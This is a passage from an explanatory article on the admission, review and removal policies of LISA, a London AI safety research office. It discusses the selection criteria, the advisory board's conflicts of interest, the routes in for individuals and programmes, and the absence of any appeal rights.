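LISA has not explained the change, and it is unclear what it means for somebody who works alone and wants a permanent desk. LISA describes visiting membership as a way for people whose main workplace is elsewhere to come in occasionally, and it now mentions residents' privileges only for people who belong to a member organisation. However, LISA's undated public price list includes a hot desk (any unoccupied desk) for individuals and teams at £450 a month, so a visiting member may be able to rent one full time.

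LISA expected many of its members to be part-time. Replying to a comment on LISA's behalf, James Fox said he expected applications from foreign researchers who wanted a short-term base in London, and from experts in Britain who would come in once or twice a week.

### What LISA looks for

Fox and colleagues promised "a rigorous selection process" but did not define its three criteria. Fit with the mission is the easiest to interpret, because LISA has restated the mission several times. In its strategy overview, LISA said it supports "professional AI safety projects in London", which suggests that an interest in the subject is not enough. Organisers who want to run a programme at the office must support LISA's purpose of advancing AI safety for the public benefit and reducing the risk of global catastrophes from AI.

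LISA seems to apply this test loosely. Its office has housed Tarbell, which supports journalists, and Pivotal scheduled a fellowship on biological threats there. LISA may have judged Pivotal as an organisation and then let it choose its own subjects.

Research competence doesn't have to be technical. When a commenter on the founding announcement praised LISA for a 70/30 split between technical and non-technical work, Fox replied that there was "certainly no rigid split".

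Residents also needed a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and evidence of humility and curiosity. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA would "predominantly" admit such people, which left room for exceptions. Fox and colleagues also thought that support for individuals should go mostly to those who already had a mentor or collaborators, or whose record and temperament were so good that they would work well with new ones. This is a sensible way to avoid filling the office with people who make little progress, but it disadvantages isolated researchers, who have the most to gain from working around colleagues.

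LISA planned to ask MATS mentors, PhD supervisors or industry employers for references, and to draw on its team's experience of selecting mentors and participants for MATS. A former supervisor can say whether somebody does good research, but humility is harder to establish, and the founders did not say what would count as evidence of it.

LISA may have more detailed rules. Fox told the commenter that LISA would judge applications by the criteria in a separate membership document. The December 2025 membership page has headings for the criteria and for the review of applicants. The archived copy has no text under either heading, but the text may appear only when readers click to open those sections.

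### Who decides

LISA said in its Manifund appeal that its research director, operations director and advisory board were "in charge of new membership applications". It did not say whether they voted, whether a single adviser could block an applicant, or who decided if the directors and advisers disagreed.

The founding advisory board had five members: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Callum McDougall of ARENA, Henry Sleight of MATS, and Jamie Bernardi. The founders did not give the advisers' organisations, but they wrote that the board consisted of member organisations' leaders. Bernardi therefore presumably came from BlueDot Impact, the only other organisation their opening summary named as a current occupant.

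The five advisers who helped to choose new tenants also represented the existing ones. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA met with them frequently to make sure that they felt heard and had their needs met, so that LISA would remain the most attractive home for their organisations.

LISA's 2025 advertisement for a chief executive listed coordinating admissions among the duties. This could mean making the decisions or only organising them for the board. LISA has not published a newer list of advisers, but if it still has a board of member organisations' leaders, some of them are probably new. BlueDot has mostly left the office, and in 2026 LASR Labs listed McDougall's employer as Google DeepMind. Fox, the research director who shared responsibility for the decisions, has also left.

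The trustees remain responsible for whatever the chief executive and the advisers decide. No public rule requires the trustees to approve individual members, and doing so would be impractical with so many people coming and going.

### A researcher working alone

Suppose a researcher finishes MATS in 2024 and wants to continue a project in London without an employer. The researcher fills in LISA's application form. LISA's managers and advisers compare the application with the criteria, and LISA asks a MATS mentor for a reference. If LISA accepts the application, the researcher either pays for a desk or asks for a subsidy, which LISA grants at its discretion.

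The founders did not mention an interview, a deadline for decisions, or a right to hear the reasons for a refusal. It is unclear how people became residents, since the 2024 membership page had application links only for affiliates and visitors. LISA may have invited some visitors to stay, or residents may have applied through the general form in the founding announcement.

LISA's December 2025 rules gave individual applicants only a link for visiting membership. LISA still counted individuals among its official members in May 2026, when it reserved a members' section of its events calendar for people it had admitted "as individuals, organisations or programmes".

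### A small organisation that wants desks

An organisation applies as a single body. If LISA admits it, its staff can reserve desks directly, and it can ask for a private office. LISA recommends dedicated space for organisations and programmes, at £648 a month, presumably per desk.

LISA has not said how it adapts its criteria for organisations. A new company may have no research record, so LISA would presumably look at the founders' work. It also hasn't said whether it vets a member organisation's later hires. It probably doesn't, since organisations are admitted as a whole so that their staff can use the office. But LISA can exclude an individual employee afterwards, so an organisation can't guarantee a new recruit a place.

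LISA has not published an order of priority for choosing between good applicants when it has too few desks. This is the largest gap in its published rules. LISA has already outgrown its office, according to its chief executive. It could give priority to whoever applied first, to the best research, or to existing members that want to expand.

### A participant in a hosted programme

Most newcomers to the field can avoid LISA's own selection by joining a programme that runs there. LASR Labs, for example, took applications for its winter 2027 programme until 20 September 2026. Applicants then had a skills assessment and an interview, with offers due in November. Those who accept will work full time at LISA, and LASR Labs provides them with office space, food and £15,000 for living costs.

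LASR Labs sets no specific requirements for experience. Its past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. Few could have met LISA's test for residents when they arrived. The lower standard makes sense for a supervised 13-week stay, and LISA relies on the programme's organisers to choose participants well.

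A programme may also be the best preparation for applying to LISA as an individual. Participants leave with a research paper and a supervisor who can write a reference, and either could help them meet LISA's requirement for a good record or a convincing reference. Residents also had to show humility and curiosity. Equally able people who live far from London or can't take three months off work have to build a record or find a referee in another way.

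### Reviews and the right to withdraw membership

Fox and colleagues planned to evaluate residents' impact routinely, to check that LISA was still the best place to support their work, but gave no timetable or measure of impact. They also planned to keep gathering views on which areas of AI safety were most valuable and to change LISA's priorities accordingly. A resident doing good work could therefore lose support if their research area came to be seen as less valuable.

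Such reviews would be difficult to do well, because research can take years to prove useful and a review after six months would favour people who publish quickly. LISA has not published the results of any review, so it is unclear whether the plan went ahead. The only evaluation listed in the chief executive's duties is of LISA itself, through "impact analyses".

LISA's December 2025 rules allow it to withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from individuals, whole organisations, single employees of a member organisation, and participants in the middle of a programme. The rules mention no notice period, duty to give reasons or right of appeal.

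People at LISA discuss sensitive research within earshot of one another, and the managers may need this power to act quickly if somebody leaks that research or harasses a colleague. Requiring proof and a hearing first could leave other members at risk. But the managers could also use the power against a member who has merely become unpopular or has criticised LISA. An organisation that lost its membership would have to find a new office for all its staff, perhaps while running a programme.

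Members may have protections beyond those in the rules. A tenant with a private office may have a contract with a notice period. LISA's trustees must use their powers in good faith and for the charity's purposes, and the Equality Act 2010 forbids LISA from excluding people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. But these protections don't give an ordinary member a simple way to challenge a decision. LISA could easily fix that by letting a trustee with no ties to the case hear appeals after the member has left the building.

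### Insiders judging newcomers

The advisory board's role in admissions creates a conflict of interest. A new organisation might compete with an adviser's own organisation for desks, for money from the same funder, and for recruits from the same small group of researchers. An adviser who wanted to keep a rival out would not have to admit it, even privately, because "cultural fit" is vague enough to justify almost any refusal.

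Favouritism towards familiar people is probably a bigger problem than deliberate obstruction. MATS supplied most of LISA's founding team, one of its advisers and some of its referees. James Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA had not yet advertised itself "beyond word of mouth", so its first members must mostly have heard of it from people they knew. Some decision-makers also had close ties to applicants. Fox, for instance, has published forum posts for ARENA, one of the programmes that LISA hosts. An outsider with a good research record could still get in, but would need to know that LISA existed and find a referee LISA trusted.

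LISA's main defence, that judging AI safety research takes expertise, is partly convincing. The field has few agreed standards, and an office manager could not tell a promising new idea from a confused one. Many of the people who could tell the difference already worked at LISA. Member organisations also have reasons to welcome strong newcomers, who may become collaborators or employees. The five advisers' organisations did quite different work, so a rival to Apollo would not necessarily have been a rival to ARENA or BlueDot.

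LISA could get expert advice without letting existing tenants make the decision. It could ask them for an opinion on the research and leave the choice to its staff, or ask advisers to take no part in applications from their competitors. LISA's trustees have legal duties as directors to avoid conflicts of interest. Advisers who aren't trustees normally don't, so LISA would need its own rule for them, and it has not published one.

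The founders also responded to the worry that everyone at LISA would think alike. They promised to guard against groupthink and planned to support many approaches to AI safety. If all the researchers relied on the same idea and it turned out to be wrong, all their work would fail. With a wide enough range, the founders expected some ideas to fail while others succeeded.

There is some evidence that they achieved this range. In the Manifund appeal, LISA credited its residents with helping to develop six research agendas, including methods for finding recognisable concepts inside AI models, attempts to define when a model understands its own situation, and mathematical work on cause and effect. However, all six came through the MATS extension, so although the subjects varied, the same programme had selected the researchers, who may share assumptions about what matters. The later arrival of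 policy researchers and journalists is better evidence that LISA is open to different kinds of people.

The trade-off may change in 2027, when LISA will have six floors in King's Cross. It will have less reason to turn away a good organisation for lack of space, and it will need tenants to help pay for the building. Existing members may then worry more about LISA admitting people too easily than about it turning people away.

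LISA has published no figures on applications, acceptances, refusals, removals or appeals. It counts more than 50 affiliations among its researchers, which suggests a wide spread, but the count excludes rejected applicants. The most useful figure would be the acceptance rate for applicants with no previous connection to MATS or a member organisation, compared with the rate for other applicants.
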